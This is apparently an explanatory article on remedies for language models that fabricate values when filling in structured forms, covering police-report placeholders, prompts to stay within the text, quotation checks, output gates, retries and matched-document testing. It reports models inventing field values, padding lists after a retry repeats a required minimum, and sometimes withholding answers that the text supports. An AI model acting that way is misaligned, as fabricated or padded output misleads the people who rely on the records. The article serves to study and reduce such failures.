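The body-camera maker Axon sells software called Draft One that drafts police reports from a camera's audio and leaves gaps for what the officer has to add. The sample report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a traffic stop and contains the line "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]". According to Police Magazine, officers have to edit every gap, by adding information or removing it, and then sign off on the report.

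With a gap like this, the software doesn't have to invent a justification, but some of the pressure shifts to the officer, who is prompted for a reason even if they had no particular one for giving a warning. Other gaps in the sample prompt the officer for things that may never have happened, such as further actions after the warning.

An officer can also delete the brackets, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out (in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The remaining text reads smoothly, so a lawyer who reads it later can't tell that anything was missing. EFF's investigation also found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software wrote. ACLU (2024) calls the gaps a "purported" safeguard and doubts that every officer will review a draft carefully.

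These sources describe the product and its critics' concerns, but they don't compare error rates with and without gaps. They are better evidence of how people can misuse placeholders than of whether placeholders reduce fabrication.

A placeholder that nobody deletes or fills can reach the final document, as the row of X's did in a published conference reference. Software can easily search for leftover brackets before a document goes out, but it can't check whether a person replaced them with something true.

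### Comparing the remedies

Developers can also keep the form and change the prompt or check the output. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a short instruction to stay within the supplied text. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested software that blocks poorly supported answers. The table compares these with some of the remedies already described. Each study counts something different, so the table doesn't rank the remedies.

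| Remedy | Study | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape values | Usman, GPT-5.5 | Forms with a fabrication | 100% | 0% |
| "N/A" under an enforced minimum | Barali and Paudel | Lists with too many entries | 90.1% | 51.0% |
| Instruction to stay within the text | Mohammadi, Haiku 4.5 | Gaps filled with a claim | 71% | 0% |
| Instruction to stay within the text | Mohammadi, Llama 3.1 8B | Gaps filled with a claim | 90% | 6% |
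| Software that blocks answers | Hintsanen, GPT-4o | Questions answered without adequate evidence | 30% | 18% |
| Human review | Takano | Unsupported claims per résumé | 6.80 | 2.82 |

### An instruction not to go beyond the text

Mohammadi wrote three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and supplied texts that covered only some of the parts. The ordinary prompt just introduced the text as reference material. The stricter prompt told the model to answer only from the text and to say when the text didn't cover something. It combined a prohibition with permission to abstain, so the study can't separate their effects.

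The figures of 71% and 90% are not quite fabrication rates, because a claim from a model's own knowledge counted as unsupported even if it was true, and nobody had told the models to stay within the text. The drop still shows that both models could follow that instruction when given it.

Llama, the smaller model, wrongly withheld 7% of the parts that the text did cover, up from 1%, while Haiku withheld none. Both models also overstated claims in the text. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The measured rate depended on the judge. In answers written under the strict prompt, Haiku 4.5 found unsupported additions in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%.

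This error may be hard to avoid in a form, because a numeric field for the required score accepts 6.5 but not the word "most".

### Prose first, then the form

A model can also answer in prose and then put the answer into the form. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, though it required a second call to the model. In Fan's tests, delaying the format recovered 80% of the performance Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost.

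Neither study measured fabrication. Usman's results suggest that the method would help GPT-5.5, which almost always wrote that there were no replies when it answered in prose. The second step could then record this in the form, if the form has a value for it. The results also suggest that the method would do little for Sonnet 4.6, which invented reactions in prose too.

Letting the model think before it fills in the form is not an adequate substitute. When Barali and Paudel turned on thinking for Qwen3.5-9B, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 43–47% to 81–83% in cases where the model was shown a minimum number of entries. In nearly nine out of ten of the padded outputs, the thinking contained a phrase about the document having too few items.

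### A quotation for every value

A form can require the model to quote a passage from the document to support each value. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) used this method to extract settings from satellite test records. A program then checked that each quotation appeared in the records and that its numbers and units matched the value, and removed any value that failed.

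The check turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, which are easier to notice. It also removed correct values whose quotations were incomplete or abbreviated. The share of true values recovered fell to 91.5% for Qwen-plus and 89.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Exact matching works badly for tables and figures, where there may be no sentence to copy. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports searching for each supporting passage in the original paper. At a similarity threshold of 80%, 7.7% of the passages had no match. Excluding passages that interpreted tables and figures lowered the share to 1.4%.

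A genuine quotation may also fail to support the value. A model could return "frustrated" for the ticket and quote "priority: high", which does appear there. In Barali and Paudel's tests with a shown minimum, 46.6% of the surplus entries passed a check that they occurred in the document, because they were real text of the wrong kind. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) therefore includes a manual review of 100 quotations, in which the author rated each one as supporting its value fully, partly or not at all, or as impossible to judge. This takes longer than matching text, but it can catch real quotations that don't support the value.

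### A gate outside the model

Hintsanen's software does not ask the model whether it has enough evidence. It computes three scores between 0 and 1:

- *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question.
- *P* is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one.
- *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

It combines them into a support deficit and blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55:

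$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

The main test has only 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. In the first kind, the question comes with a text that contains the answer. In the other four, the answer is not in the text, two sources contradict each other, the text is related but lacks the answer, or the question is unanswerable and comes with a demand for a confident reply. The model should abstain on these 40 questions. A second test uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without any text, and counts every answer as a hallucination. The table shows the hallucination rates in per cent.

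| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 questions | GPT-4o-mini, 50 | GPT-4o, 50 | GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 questions | GPT-4o-mini, 100 | GPT-4o, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 38 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 24 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The table does not support Hintsanen's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. For the two stronger models, the instruction alone reached 0% in both tests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate to the instruction prevented one more error out of 50.

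The gate looks most useful for GPT-3.5-turbo in the second test, where it blocked everything the instruction let through. But *C* is always zero when no text is supplied, so an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. Blocking every answer when no text was supplied would have scored perfectly without any calculation.

When the sources contradicted each other, the gate alone let through seven of ten answers from each of the stronger models. These models picked one source and kept using it. With scores of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, the deficit is 0.54, just under the limit. The same could happen on a form. If a model returned "frustrated" every time, *A* and *P* would both be 1, and the deficit would be 0.33 even if the ticket never used the word.

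The drawbacks are clearer than the benefits. The instruction made both stronger models decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate declined none. Hintsanen reports that the combination takes 22 calls to the model per question, although the steps listed in the paper add up to only seven. The study, which Hintsanen calls a proof of concept, tested three old OpenAI models on 50 questions that Hintsanen wrote by hand. With ten questions of each kind, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 28%.

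### What blocking and retrying cost

A checker can also remove individual claims instead of whole answers. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a verifier marked 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in 916 answers. Deleting them all left 62% of the claims. Replacing some of them with text from the source left 72%, and letting a model try to rewrite them first left 79%. Keeping more text isn't always better, because a rewritten claim can still be wrong.

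Forms also cause problems when a program rejects an honest output. Many pipelines send the output back to the model with the error message, and OpenAI suggests retries for its older JSON mode. Barali and Paudel tested this on lists shorter than the required minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, a single retry raised the share of lists with too many entries from 10.0% to 69.0%. Kimi K3's share was 14.0% before the retry and 78.3% after it. The models added entries because the error message repeated the minimum. Retrying until the form is full can therefore replace an honest short list with a padded one, so it would be safer to send short lists to a person.

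Human review has limits too, since Takano's reviewer missed almost half of the new unsupported claims.

### A test with matched documents

Usman suggests a program that flags every required enum without an escape value, and claims that it would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study. But it would have missed the small models that fabricated every time even when they had an escape value. A developer can inspect a schema to see whether it includes an escape value, but has to run the model to see whether the model uses it.

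A developer can test a new form by collecting 100 real documents that contain a particular value and making a copy of each without the passage that supports it. The value should not appear anywhere else in the copy. Some copies should keep a misleading clue, such as a claim's status next to a blank for the service line's status. The developer then runs the originals and copies through the whole pipeline, including any library conversion and retries, once with the old form and once with the new one. Running them again with a prose prompt that asks for the same fields would show whether the form itself makes a difference.

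The company can use the copies to find fabrications and the originals to find true values that the model leaves out. Suppose the test gives the rates in the first two rows below, and the company expects 1,000 documents, 100 of which lack the value.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates when the value is missing | 50% | 5% |
| Omits the value when it is present | 1% | 8% |
| Fabrications in 1,000 documents | 50 | 5 |
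| True values lost in 1,000 documents | 9 | 72 |

The new form prevents 45 fabrications but omits 63 more true values. It is the better choice if a fabrication does more than 1.4 times as much harm as an omission (63 ÷ 45). That is surely true in a field for drug allergies, but may not be in one for a customer's mood. The developer should also count outputs the program rejects, since someone has to deal with them.

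Testing 100 documents is enough to find a large problem but not to rule out a small one. If a model fabricates nothing in 100 documents, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 documents. Running the same document many times can show whether the results are stable, but it does not replace testing new documents. With the temperature at 0, Mohammadi ran one question ten times in a day, and nine of the verdicts matched. Six days later, three more runs all gave the opposite verdict. A developer should repeat the test from time to time, even if the form hasn't changed.
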